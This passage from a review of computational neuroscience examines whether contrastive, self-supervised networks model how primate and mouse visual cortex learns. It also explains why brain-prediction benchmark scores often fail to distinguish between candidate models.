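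Yamins points out that real video is harder to learn from because it contains fewer distinct examples, shows them from more viewpoints, and arrives in order rather than shuffled. He estimates that SAYCam amounts to about a tenth of a year of one child's experience. A child at the end of the recording period has seen many times more than the network, so the gap could partly be due to a shortage of data.

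The gap was also more serious for object recognition than for neural prediction. Yamins says that algorithms trained on the developmental video then available did not learn very strong representations, and he shows their weaker categorisation results as evidence. A network can apparently predict neurons nearly as well as another while recognising objects noticeably less well.

The training and test data are also mismatched, because the cameras recorded the lives of human children but the neurons belonged to adult macaques with quite different visual experience. The result supports the idea that a network trained on a general objective can learn brain-like features from limited, messy input, but the training doesn't simulate how those monkeys developed.

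### Adding a few labels

Children do receive some labels, for example when a parent points at a dog and names it. To test what a small number of labels could add, Zhuang and colleagues used about 36,000 labelled ImageNet images, just under 3% of the total, and 1,242,000 unlabelled ones.

Their method, local label propagation, gives an unlabelled image a provisional label, or pseudolabel, based on labelled images with nearby embeddings. The weight of each neighbour's label depends on its distance from the image and on how densely packed the embeddings around that neighbour are. In a simplified example, if two neighbours labelled "dog" have weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and one labelled "wolf" has a weight of 0.2, the image receives the pseudolabel "dog", which has 0.8 of the total weight.

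The network then trains on both the pseudolabels and the structure of the unlabelled images. For each image $x$, the loss is roughly

$$L_{\text{semi}}(x) = c\,\big[L_{\text{LA}}(x) + L_{\text{CE}}(y,\hat y)\big]$$

where $L_{\text{LA}}$ is the local aggregation loss and $L_{\text{CE}}$ measures how far the network's predicted category $y$ is from the pseudolabel $\hat y$. The confidence $c$ reduces the influence of images whose neighbours disagree. As the embedding improves, so do the pseudolabels, much as better embeddings lead to better neighbours in local aggregation.

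The researchers also compared the networks with human behaviour. People looked at a fixation point for 500 milliseconds, saw an image for 100 milliseconds, and then had up to a second to choose between the correct category and one wrong alternative. There were 24 categories, including bears, elephants, guitars and tanks. For each network, the researchers trained linear classifiers on its second-to-last layer to perform the same task.

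They then compared the networks' errors with people's. Suppose people often mistake a particular picture of a rhino for an elephant but never for a fork. A network that makes the same mistakes resembles people more closely than one that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes. The researchers recorded these confusions for each image and category, correlated the network's pattern with the human pattern, and corrected for noise. The noise ceiling was 0.697.

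Local label propagation produced more human-like errors than purely unsupervised training. So did Mean Teacher, another semi-supervised method that trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly changing average of itself. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on one particular way of spreading labels. Both methods still produced less human-like errors than training on all of ImageNet's labels.

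Contrastive networks trained without labels predicted neural responses as well as the supervised network did, but their errors on the behavioural test were less like people's. Labels may matter more for the final choice than for most of the activity in the ventral stream, since participants had to use category names they had learned over many years. The supervised network may also have had features that the neural regression didn't detect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

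Even the "unsupervised" networks needed labels for this test and for the earlier tests of object recognition. The networks learned their features without labels, but the researchers then trained the final classifiers on labelled images to link those features to words such as "elephant".

### What the model leaves out

Zhuang and colleagues present contrastive learning as a strong candidate for a biologically plausible theory of how primates learn to see. Its plausibility comes mainly from the objective and, when the networks are trained on SAYCam, from the training images. The architecture and learning rule are less realistic.

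ResNet-18 is purely feedforward and gives one fixed response to each image. Real neurons keep changing their activity after an image appears, partly because later areas send signals back to earlier ones. The network can't model these changes, and the test doesn't detect this limitation because it reduces each neuron's activity to one number per image.

The network also learns by backpropagation. To calculate how a weight in an early layer should change, backpropagation uses the weights of every layer between it and the output. A synapse in V1 has no obvious way to get this information about connections in V4 and IT. Ramjee, summarising the paper's limits, writes that backpropagation has several features that make it unlikely to work in a real organism. Replacing labels with a contrastive objective changes what the error measures, but the error still reaches the early layers in the same way.

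The stored embeddings are another problem for instance recognition and local aggregation. At 128 numbers for each of 1.2 million images, they contain about 154 million values, more than ten times the number of weights in ResNet-18. An infant would need some other way to compare what it sees now with what it saw before. SimCLR avoids this permanent memory by comparing images within a batch, but it still must process many unrelated images together.

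SAYCam also leaves out much of early development, since its recordings begin only when the children are six months old. Waves of spontaneous activity pass through the retina before birth, and newborns see poorly for months, so the visual system starts learning from signals quite unlike sharp video. Touch, sound and the child's own movements could also help it learn. The networks received none of these signals.

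## What later studies found about learning without labels

Since the 2021 study, researchers have made similar comparisons in people and mice, used other measures, and trained networks on video closer to what infants see. Contrastive networks have mostly compared well with supervised ones, but both fail to capture some of the same structure in the brain.

### Human visual cortex

In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez trained AlexNet with instance-prototype contrastive learning. The program makes five altered versions of each image, and the network converts each version into an embedding of 128 numbers. Training moves the five embeddings towards their average (the prototype) and away from the stored embeddings of the last 4,096 images. The stored embeddings contain about 524,000 values, far fewer than instance recognition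 needs to store, so it is a little easier to imagine an infant having such a memory.

The brain data came from fMRI scans of people viewing two sets of images, one with eight items at five orientations each and one with 72 everyday inanimate objects. Konkle and Alvarez combined an encoding model with RSA. They used the network to predict each voxel's responses to new images, then compared the distances between the predicted patterns with the distances between the measured ones. The table gives the percentage of explainable variance that each kind of network accounted for.

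| Images | Region | Contrastive (%) | Supervised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated items | V1–V3 | 88 | 82 |
| Rotated items | Posterior object cortex | 84 | 91 |
| Rotated items | Anterior object cortex | 94 | 87 |
| Inanimate objects | V1–V3 | 74 | 65 |
| Inanimate objects | Posterior object cortex | 47 | 41 |
| Inanimate objects | Anterior object cortex | 32 | 28 |

The supervised networks never did significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons, but they were much better at recognising objects. A nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labelled 59% of ImageNet images with the supervised network and 37% with the contrastive ones.

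Both kinds of network leave about two thirds of the explainable variance in the last row unexplained. Konkle and Alvarez tried to close this gap with newer contrastive methods, including SimCLR, and with deeper networks. Classification accuracy across these networks ranged from 26% to 73%, but the more accurate ones did not match the anterior region any better, and neither did a network trained on SAYCam. The unexplained variance may reflect object shape. In the same brain data, people's judgements of similarity in shape matched the anterior region better than their judgements of similarity in meaning, and convolutional networks rely heavily on local texture. Adding labels is unlikely to help, since the supervised networks had them and did no better.

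The choice of measure affected one comparison. With ordinary RSA, which fits no weights, the supervised network matched the anterior region better than the contrastive networks did for the rotated items. The contrastive networks seem to have contained the relevant information, but with too little weight. Fitting also greatly improved the match for untrained networks, which came close to the trained ones in V1–V3. This is another reason to treat matches in early visual areas as weak evidence.

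### Mouse visual cortex

In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong, Zhuang, Yamins and colleagues (2023) found that contrastive networks predicted neural responses in mice better than supervised ones did. They used recordings from 1,731 neurons in six visual areas, made while mice viewed 118 natural scenes 50 times each. They fitted the mapping from network to neurons on half of the scenes, tested it on the other half, and compared its accuracy with how well one mouse's neurons predict another's.

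Earlier studies had used VGG-16 with labels and images 224 pixels wide. Mice see much less detail than primates, and their visual cortex has fewer processing stages, so Nayebi and colleagues also tried smaller images and shallower networks:

| Network | Training | Image width (pixels) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Neural predictivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Labels | 224 | 71.6 | 26.0 |
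| VGG-16 | Labels | 64 | 58.3 | 33.2 |
| VGG-16 | Instance recognition | 64 | 25.3 | 37.8 |
| AlexNet | Labels | 64 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| AlexNet | Instance recognition | 64 | 16.1 | 41.3 |

The last network reached about 90% of the between-mouse limit, compared with 56% for the first. Image size made the largest difference, but instance recognition also beat supervised training by 1 to 5 percentage points in every design that Nayebi and colleagues tested with both methods. The advantage was smaller in a second dataset that used calcium imaging, which tracks activity through fluorescence. There, AlexNet scored 31.6% with instance recognition and 30.3% with supervised training.

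The best model of mouse cortex was one of the worst at classifying ImageNet images. In the 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues, models that recognized objects better also predicted macaque IT better, but ImageNet's thousand categories poorly describe what a mouse needs to see. Mice choose correctly between two objects only about 70% of the time. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that contrastive training produces more general features, which they found transferred better to new tasks, including navigation by a simulated rodent.

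The evidence against reconstruction is also weaker in mice. In one design with six parallel streams, an autoencoder scored 37.3%, slightly above the supervised version and 0.3 percentage points below instance recognition.

### Regions for faces, bodies, scenes and words

Some regions of the human ventral stream respond most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. The brain may have built-in machinery for these categories, or may learn them through specialised tasks such as telling people apart. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) tested whether a general objective is enough to produce this selectivity. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet with Barlow Twins, which rewards similar embeddings for two altered versions of the same image and penalises redundancy among the numbers in an embedding.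 Barlow Twins never directly compares different images, but it still leads the network to tell them apart.

The researchers then used the same kind of localiser that fMRI researchers use to look for selective units. In one late layer, 35.7% of units preferred one of the four categories. In an untrained network, 14.6% did, and those preferences did not carry over to a second set of images.

Prince and colleagues next silenced all the units selective for one category and measured accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five guesses. Silencing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53 points on the ten classes it affected most, which included several dog breeds and objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy on those ten classes by about 2 points. Silencing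 the word units lowered accuracy most for insects and for objects such as padlocks. Silencing random sets of units of the same size produced no such pattern. The researchers used one set of images to choose the worst-affected classes and another to measure the drop in accuracy.

To compare the network with the brain, they used fMRI data from eight people and predicted each region only from units with the matching preference. They allowed no negative weights and encouraged the regression to use few units. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.58 for one face region, 0.69 for a scene region, 0.48 for a body region and 0.28 for a word region. A network trained only to recognise faces reached 0.32 for the same face region. The restriction on weights mattered a lot because an ordinary regression can predict a face region from scene units by giving them negative weights.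 With ordinary regression, units of every preference did reasonably well.

An AlexNet trained with labels also developed selective units that predicted these regions. The experiments therefore show that a network can develop this specialisation without labels or a face task, but they give no reason to prefer contrastive training to supervised training.

In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) ran a more detailed test on eight ResNet-50 networks trained without labels. They scanned 32 people and located two regions, the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes. They used the same images and contrasts to find face and scene units in the networks. They averaged the responses of each region and each group of units to 40 kinds of image (5,152 images in all) and correlated the averages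 without fitting any weights.

The mean correlation was 0.73 for faces and 0.93 for scenes. Without images of the preferred category, the correlations were still 0.59 and 0.83, so the units also matched the regions in how they ranked other images. For example, the face area and face units both preferred curved objects to angular ones, while the scene area and scene units preferred angular objects. The networks also reproduced the face area's preference for animals over large objects, even in distorted images that people could not recognise.

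Some specific effects were missing despite the high correlations:

- The face area responded more to cartoon faces than to objects. Only one of the eight networks did, and four had the opposite preference.
- The face area also responded more to eyes alone than to objects. Four networks agreed and three had the opposite preference.
- The scene area preferred an empty room to a group of furniture. Three networks agreed and four had the opposite preference.

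Janini and Cichy take the first two results as signs that the networks are only partly tuned to the shape of a face. The networks' training images could explain the last result, because only 0.2% of a sample from ImageNet showed an empty room. Janini and Cichy did not test networks trained on specialised tasks, so the brain may still need such tasks to produce the effects that these networks lack.

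### Training on what infants see

Zhuang and colleagues' networks did worse when they learned from SAYCam than from ImageNet, especially at recognising objects. One possible reason is that SAYCam's head-camera video differs from what reaches a child's visual cortex. Newborns have blurry vision and see little colour, and older infants choose where to look.

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) imitated the early limits of vision by starting with almost grey, heavily blurred training images and making them colourful and sharp over five stages. They also trained the networks to give neighbouring video frames similar embeddings. The videos circled single objects from ten categories, and the tests included images corrupted by noise, blur or simulated weather. For a ResNet trained with SimCLR, the error score on corrupted images was 72.0% when training combined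 the colour, blur and neighbouring-frame methods, and between 84.8% and 86.9% with any one alone. The score also depended on the order of the colour stages. It was 84.8% when training moved from grey to colour, 87.3% when the stages were mixed and 94.1% when they were reversed.

Cai and colleagues then trained networks on SAYCam, with the infant-like stages first and standard training afterwards. For the same kind of network, this raised accuracy on labelled SAYCam frames from 54.9% to 63.0%. It didn't improve accuracy on ImageNet photographs (74.6%, compared with 75.2% for standard training) and lowered it on silhouettes (41.1%, compared with 54.4%), although the silhouette test had only three categories.

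This work tested performance, not neural responses. Its closest link to the brain is a measure of how much small changes in the weights affect the network's output. The measure rose early in training and then fell, as synapse density in macaque V1 does over a lifetime. Cai and colleagues regard this as a sign of similar development, but many quantities rise and then fall, and these two measure different things over different timescales.

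In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026) used head-camera and eye-tracking recordings of 38 toddlers, about 18 months old on average, who each played with a caregiver and the same 24 toys for about 15 minutes. The researchers cropped each frame to a 14-degree-wide area around the child's gaze and trained a ResNet-18 to give similar embeddings to views close together in time. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the toys.

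| Part of the toddler's view used for training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 14 degrees around the gaze | 86.3 |
| 14 degrees at the centre of the camera image | 83.8 |
| 14 degrees at random positions | 73.6 |
| Whole camera image | 78.4 |

Using a smaller central area of the camera image produced most of the improvement over the whole image, and following the child's gaze added another 2.5 points. With toddlers' views, accuracy was highest when the training matched views up to 1.5 seconds apart, but with adults' views, longer intervals only lowered it. Toddlers looked for longer at an object they were holding, so two of their views 1.5 seconds apart were more likely to show the same toy.

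Yu and colleagues measured only recognition of these 24 toys and did not compare their results with neural data. The toddlers also already had at least a year of visual experience, while the network started from random weights.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, 2026) tested both a network's performance and how well it predicted neural responses. They trained the network on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, aged about five months to five years. The network receives one complete frame and 10% of the patches of a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and must predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what the objects look like, and the visible patches of the second show how they have moved.

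The trained network can then perform visual tasks without a classifier trained on labels. To find the outline of a cup, for example, the program shifts one patch of the cup and checks which other pixels the network predicts will move with it. Given two images from slightly different viewpoints, the network identified which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy. Training on 132 hours from a single child gave similar results on most tasks. However, the researchers had to design a procedure for each task. They suggest that evolution could have supplied equivalent procedures in children.

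Aw and colleagues used human fMRI and the macaque recordings by Papale and colleagues to measure how much neural predictivity fell when a network learned from children's video instead of its standard training videos. In the higher visual areas, it fell by 10.4% for V-JEPA2, another network that learns from video without labels, but by only 2.1% and 1.5% for the smaller and larger versions of their own network. These drops don't show which network had the highest final score, but they suggest that part of the SAYCam gap came from the learning method and not only from the video.

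This network is also trained to predict pixels, so its success on the tasks limits what can be concluded about pixel prediction from PredNet's poor results in 2021. That success depended on how information was hidden during training. The network performed substantially worse when Aw and colleagues hid equal parts of both frames.

### Training each stage separately

All of these networks learned by backpropagation through many layers, which few neuroscientists think a brain could do. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) trained a network based on AlexNet in three stages, meant to correspond to V1, V2 and V4. Each stage has its own loss, and no error signal passes between stages.

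The loss is a simplified form of manifold capacity. The program makes a short artificial video by gradually shifting and resizing its view of a photograph. The network converts each frame into an embedding of length 1, and the average over the frames is the video's centroid. The centroids for a batch of videos form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the loss is

$$L = -\|C\|_*$$

where $\|C\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. With two videos, the norm is largest, at 2, if each video's embeddings are identical across frames and the two centroids are perpendicular. If both videos have the same centroid, it is only 1.41. It is also 1.41 if the centroids are perpendicular but each one averages two perpendicular embeddings, because the centroids then have a length of only 0.71. The loss therefore rewards a stage both for ignoring changes within a video and for separating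 different videos. Later stages average over larger areas and longer periods, so they have to ignore larger changes.

Yerxa and colleagues tested the network on 102 neurons in V1, 103 in V2 and 211 in V4, all from macaques. In all three areas it predicted responses better than an AlexNet trained with labels. It did about as well as an AlexNet trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, which is a strong model of early visual cortex. In V1, hand-designed filters that respond to a pattern's orientation and fineness predicted responses much better than any trained network did. Predictions became slightly worse in every area when the researchers removed the restriction that kept error signals from passing between stages.

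The method still uses backpropagation within each stage, through one or two convolutional layers and a small extra network that computes the loss. Yerxa and colleagues also acknowledge that the nuclear norm has no obvious biological counterpart, and they didn't test IT.

### Evidence that the cortex learns without labels

A network's match with an adult brain doesn't show how that brain learned. Konkle and Alvarez present their networks as proof of what a system can learn from images, not as a direct model of how the brain learns. Another reason for caution is that Conwell and colleagues (2024) found that many quite different networks predict human visual cortex about equally well. To find out how the brain learns, researchers have to change an animal's experience and see how its neurons respond.

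*Unsupervised natural experience rapidly alters invariant object representation in visual cortex* (Li and DiCarlo, 2008) tested whether the brain can learn without labels that different images show the same object. When a monkey looks at an object that appears at the edge of its vision, the image moves across the retina but the object stays the same. The brain could learn from this that the images before and after the eye movement belong together. Li and DiCarlo gave the monkeys no labels, but at one position on the retina they swapped the object for another while the monkey's eyes were moving. Within an hour or two, IT neurons that had preferred one of the two objects began to lose that preference at the altered position, but not at a control position.

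Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) connected this plasticity to behaviour in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity in inferior temporal cortex*. People saw sequences in which an object's identity changed along with its size, and they became worse at telling the objects apart at the affected size. The researchers then simulated a population of IT neurons using a learning rule fitted to recordings from monkeys. The simulation largely predicted the direction, size and time course of the changes in people's performance. Because the neural and behavioural data came from different species, the link between them depends on the simulation.

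*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared learning with and without reward in mice. The researchers recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex. Some mice learned to tell visual patterns apart for a reward, while others ran past the same patterns without a reward. Most of the neural changes in the rewarded mice also appeared in the unrewarded ones, so seeing the patterns was enough to cause them. A signal that anticipated the reward appeared only in the rewarded mice. Mice that had already seen the patterns without reward later learned the task faster, much as a network trained without labels needs fewer labelled examples.

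These experiments are better evidence that the visual cortex learns without labels than any neural predictivity score is, but they don't identify the objective it uses. Li and DiCarlo's result fits the part of a contrastive objective that brings together views close in time. It doesn't test the part that pushes different images apart, and simpler rules that only favour slowly changing responses predict the same result. The animals were also adults, and the learning that first builds the ventral stream in infancy could follow other rules.

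## Why a high score does not single out one model

A network that predicts the responses of IT neurons better than its rivals do may not work more like IT. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) describes two groups that drew conclusions about the brain's connections from such comparisons. One argued that the ventral stream relies on recurrent connections, partly because recurrent networks predicted its responses better. The other found that purely feedforward networks resembled the brain more than networks with branches or skip connections did, and concluded that feedforward connections are important in the brain.

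This inference is safe only if networks with different mechanisms get clearly different scores. If they don't, the data can't determine which mechanism is right, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination. A model can even get the highest score with a mechanism that the brain almost certainly lacks. Han and colleagues mention a comparison of models of IT responses to faces, in which the best predictor was a graphics-style model of face shape and appearance, though nobody knows how neurons and synapses could carry out some of its operations.

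### Different networks with the same score

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million parameters. The brain data were fMRI responses of 24 people to 62 images of faces, bodies, objects and places.

The researchers used RSA with fitted weights. They reduced each layer to its 100 strongest directions of variation and computed a separate table of distances between images for each direction. They then found the weighted sum of these tables that best matched the distances in human IT, combined the layers in the same way, and tested the result on new images and new people.

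Without the weights on directions within layers, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than the normal variation between people, but none did once the weights were included. The weights more than doubled the variance that the trained networks explained, to an average of 48% of the explainable variance. Neither a network's depth nor its accuracy on ImageNet was significantly related to how well it matched IT.

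Fitting can remove real differences between networks, because two networks may have the same features in different proportions and the fitted weights can correct the proportions. Storrs and colleagues consider this reasonable when the question is which features a brain area contains. But fitting discards the evidence needed to test whether visual experience explains why the brain has more of some features than others.

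The tie could also be due to weak data, since the noise ceiling in this experiment was a correlation of only about 0.4, which would have made even substantial differences between networks hard to detect. But networks also get similar scores on better recordings. When Han and colleagues ran 15 networks through Brain-Score, including four vision transformers, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.016 for IT and 0.023 for V4. In V1, however, networks whose first stage imitates known properties of V1 neurons scored significantly higher, so building in the right mechanism can raise a score.

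Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, cite studies by Conwell and colleagues (2024) and Storrs and colleagues as evidence that very different networks can be indistinguishable after fitting. Besides fitting, a shared shortcoming can make networks score alike. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used RSA to compare 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI. They got similar results across architectures and training, and for both recurrent and non-recurrent networks. None of the networks fully captured how higher visual areas represent real objects.

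Models can also tie because they share the same features. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, searched networks with different designs, tasks and training images for directions of variation that recur across them. These shared directions were also the ones that best matched human fMRI. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain. This is good evidence that networks and brains share some features. But if the score depends mostly on what all the networks have in common, it is a poor measure of how they differ, which is what a ranking is supposed to show.

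### Simulations with a known answer

When two networks tie on brain data, they may be equally good models, or the test may be unable to tell them apart. To separate these possibilities, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew. The six candidate models were three convolutional networks, a recurrent network called CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and a network that mixes information across the image with fully connected layers. The target network, which stood in for the brain, had one of the same six designs, and in most cases it was a separately trained copy with different starting weights. They sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, added no noise, and used the same kind of images as Brain-Score's IT benchmark. A reliable method should do very well under these favourable conditions.

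Linear regression gave the correct design the highest median score for most target layers, but a different design scored highest for several layers of two convolutional networks and of CORnet-S. In one case, a researcher would have concluded that ResNet-18, which has no recurrent connections, was most like the recurrent CORnet-S. Linear CKA always ranked the correct design first, although some other designs scored nearly as high.

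Researchers usually want to identify a general principle, not an exact design, and nobody expects the brain to be one of the candidates. Han and colleagues therefore also asked whether the scores could distinguish convolution from attention when the target's own design was not among the candidates. Convolution applies the same fixed weights at every position, while attention lets each part of an image draw on every other part, with weights that depend on the content. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. Scores varied so much within each family that the two families overlapped for many layers. With regression, the difference between families was not significant for six layers of ResNet-34, three of VGG-13 and one of a large transformer. With CKA, it was not significant for seven, one and seven layers, respectively.

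The target was also easier to identify with photographs and computer-generated objects than with images of texture and noise, even in early layers. Brain-Score used texture and noise images for V1 and V2. However, there were only 135 of these images and at least 3,000 in each of the other sets, which may explain part of the difference.

The scores also have no clear maximum against which to judge a brain model. AlexNet predicted macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet with different starting weights. We would therefore expect roughly the same score if the macaque's visual cortex were an AlexNet, which it is not. The comparison is slightly inexact because many of the recordings pool several neurons and may be easier to predict than single units.

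#### How often does the true model win?

Han and colleagues left out noise. Avitan and Golan included it, but they simulated human judgments instead of neurons. Their data came from an experiment in which people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. They used about 4.5 million of these judgments and 20 vision networks:

1. Fit a linear transformation to each network's final representation so that it predicts the human judgments as well as possible.
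2. Choose one of the fitted networks and let it generate artificial judgments, with as much randomness as people show.
3. Fit all 20 original networks to the artificial judgments from scratch.
4. Check whether the network that generated the judgments is also the best at predicting new ones.

If $S_{ab}$ is the similarity of images $a$ and $b$ after the transformation, the probability that image $c$ is the odd one out is

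$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(S_{ab}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T) + \exp(S_{ac}/T) + \exp(S_{bc}/T)}$$

where $T$ controls the randomness. With $T = 1$, a similarity of 2 between $a$ and $b$, and a similarity of 1 for the other two pairs, the model chooses $c$ 58% of the time.

With a few thousand artificial judgments, the network that generated them ranked first at predicting them less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 judgments, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP often ranked first when another network had generated the data, and four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second on average at predicting their own judgments.

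Differences in network size do not seem to explain the errors. Networks with more units have transformations with more adjustable weights, but the results did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 dimensions. Two other factors predicted the errors. A network was harder to identify if the initial fit to human judgments had greatly changed its geometry, since the fitted version then had less in common with the original. It was also harder to identify if its fitted representation had many effective dimensions.

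The researchers then added ten networks and checked only whether the highest-scoring network had the right type of training (with labels, without labels, or on images paired with text). It did 73.7% of the time. A linear fit can hide differences that the training objective produced, which is a reason for caution about the tied scores of contrastive and supervised networks in the study by Zhuang and colleagues.

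Less flexible transformations made the true network easier to identify, but they also predicted people's choices less well. A researcher who chooses the method with the highest predictive accuracy will therefore tend to pick one that is bad at telling models apart. Avitan and Golan warn that their percentages may not apply to neural recordings, which contain many continuous responses per image instead of a single choice. The simulation was also too easy in one respect, because the true model was always among the candidates.

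*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a simulated zebrafish whose full circuit the researchers knew. A search guided by a language model found models that predicted the simulated fish's neural activity with state-of-the-art accuracy on test data, but these models failed on unfamiliar kinds of stimulus because they relied on statistical shortcuts. Prior information about the circuit's structure helped the search recover the real mechanism.

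### How two networks reach the same error

The eigenvalues of a layer's activity help explain why such different networks can get the same score. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) uses these eigenvalues to analyze neural prediction, and a simple version of the argument needs only ridge regression.

Suppose that a neuron has no noise and that its responses have a total variance of 1. Part of this variance, $s_i$, lies along direction $i$ of the network layer, and the rest, $s_0$, depends on something that the layer doesn't represent at all. If the directions are uncorrelated in the training images, the expected squared error on new images is

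$$E = s_0 + \sum_i s_i\left(\frac{\lambda}{n v_i + \lambda}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of training images, $v_i$ is the eigenvalue for direction $i$ (the variance of the layer's activity along it), and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. If $v_i$ is large, the bracket is close to 0 and the regression learns that part of the response almost perfectly. If $v_i$ is very small, the bracket is close to 1 and the regression learns almost nothing, even though the information is there.

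Suppose an experiment uses 1,000 images and a penalty of 1,000. Networks A and B both represent three quarters of the neuron's variance along a strong direction with a variance of 99, which contributes almost no error. Network A represents the remaining quarter along a weak direction with a variance of 0.01. The bracket for that direction is 1,000/1,010, so the error is about 0.245. Network B doesn't represent the remaining quarter at all, and its error is 0.250. No realistic experiment could distinguish the two networks, although only A represents everything the neuron responds to.

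With 100,000 images and the same penalty, A's error falls to about 0.06 while B's stays at 0.25. Measuring the error with different numbers of images can therefore reveal a difference that a single score does not show. If the recordings had no noise, a researcher could find A's weak direction without more images by lowering the penalty, but with noisy recordings a low penalty would also let the regression fit the noise.

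Likewise, a network may score higher than others because it contains more of the features the neurons respond to, or only because features that all the networks contain have more variance in it.

### Changing a network without changing its outputs

The studies so far compared networks that differ in many ways at once. Huang and colleagues started from a single trained network and changed its internal representations while keeping its outputs almost fixed. Their method works because a network's weights can usually move in many directions with little effect on its outputs.

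For example, a small network with two weights has the output $w_2 w_1 x$. With $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, the output is $6x$ and the hidden activation is $2x$. Raising $w_1$ to 2.1 and lowering $w_2$ to 2.85 gives nearly the same output, $5.985x$, but increases the hidden activation by 5%. Another small adjustment brings the output back to $6x$. Repeating these two steps could eventually lead to $w_1 = 6$ and $w_2 = 1$, which give the same output with a hidden activation three times as large as the original.

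Huang and colleagues do this with millions of weights. They find the flat directions using the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of a loss that measures how far the outputs differ from the original ones. They repeatedly take a small step along flat directions, correct the outputs by gradient descent, and recompute the directions. They can also steer the steps towards a goal, such as making the representation as different as possible from the original.

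They applied the method to a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, trained on ImageNet. Changing the weights by only 1.3% lowered its CKA with the original network below that of each of seven other trained vision models, and even below that of an untrained transformer. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. Damage to the network doesn't explain the low CKA, because random weight changes that reduced accuracy by as much left CKA above 0.98.

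#### Steering the IT score

Huang and colleagues then steered two networks towards higher or lower scores on Brain-Score's IT benchmark. One was an 86-million-parameter transformer that ranked first on the public neural ranking, and the other was the 22-million-parameter transformer, which had the lowest score of the networks they compared. On the images and recording sites used for steering, the larger network's score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, while its top category choice stayed the same for at least 94% of images.

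| What varied | Tested on | Range of IT scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the 86-million-parameter transformer | Images and sites used for steering | 0.101 |
| Weights of the 86-million-parameter transformer | New images and new sites | 0.039 |
| Weights of the 22-million-parameter transformer | New images | 0.081 |
| Architecture (seven networks) | Same benchmark | 0.074 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the range within one network matches or exceeds the gap between architectures. For the larger network, this holds only on the data used for steering. On new images and sites, its range was about half the gap. The rest of the change was specific to the images and neurons used for steering, much as a regression can fit noise in its training data. A range of 0.039 is still large compared with the standard deviation of 0.016 that Han and colleagues found on the same benchmark, although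 the two studies used different sets of networks.

The experiment shows how far the score can move. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights may vary much less, because ordinary training doesn't search for weights that raise or lower the match with a monkey's neurons. It is also unclear what changed inside the steered networks, since by the calculation above a network could improve its score by strengthening features it already had. Still, two networks with nearly the same behaviour, the same architecture and the same training history can differ in their IT scores by a good part of the gap between architectures. A small lead on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence for the higher-scoring model's architecture.

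#### Memory without fixed points

The results for small recurrent networks are easier to interpret because researchers can examine how these networks work. Huang and colleagues trained networks of 64 units on the three-bit memory task, and these stored the memories at eight stable fixed points, as Sussillo and Barak's network had. The researchers then moved the weights along flat directions without steering them towards any goal. The fixed points disappeared, but accuracy on the task stayed above 99.9%.

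The altered network held each memory in a region of activity space instead of at a point. Its activity kept drifting after the input stopped, mostly in directions that did not affect the output. If the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, activity can move from (1, 0) to (1, 5) without changing the output. Someone who knew only the task and the outputs could not tell whether the network used fixed points.

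Other tests revealed differences. One steered network recovered less well when the researchers disturbed its activity, and another gradually lost its memories when it had to hold them longer than in training. These networks were equivalent only under the conditions that Huang and colleagues had held fixed.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

The main reply to these arguments is the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024. According to this principle, a harder task has fewer solutions for a network of a given size, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. There are many ways to tell a bright picture from a dark one, but perhaps very few ways to recognise thousands of objects from any angle. If so, a network that has learned to recognise objects well will probably resemble the visual cortex, because both must use one of the few solutions.

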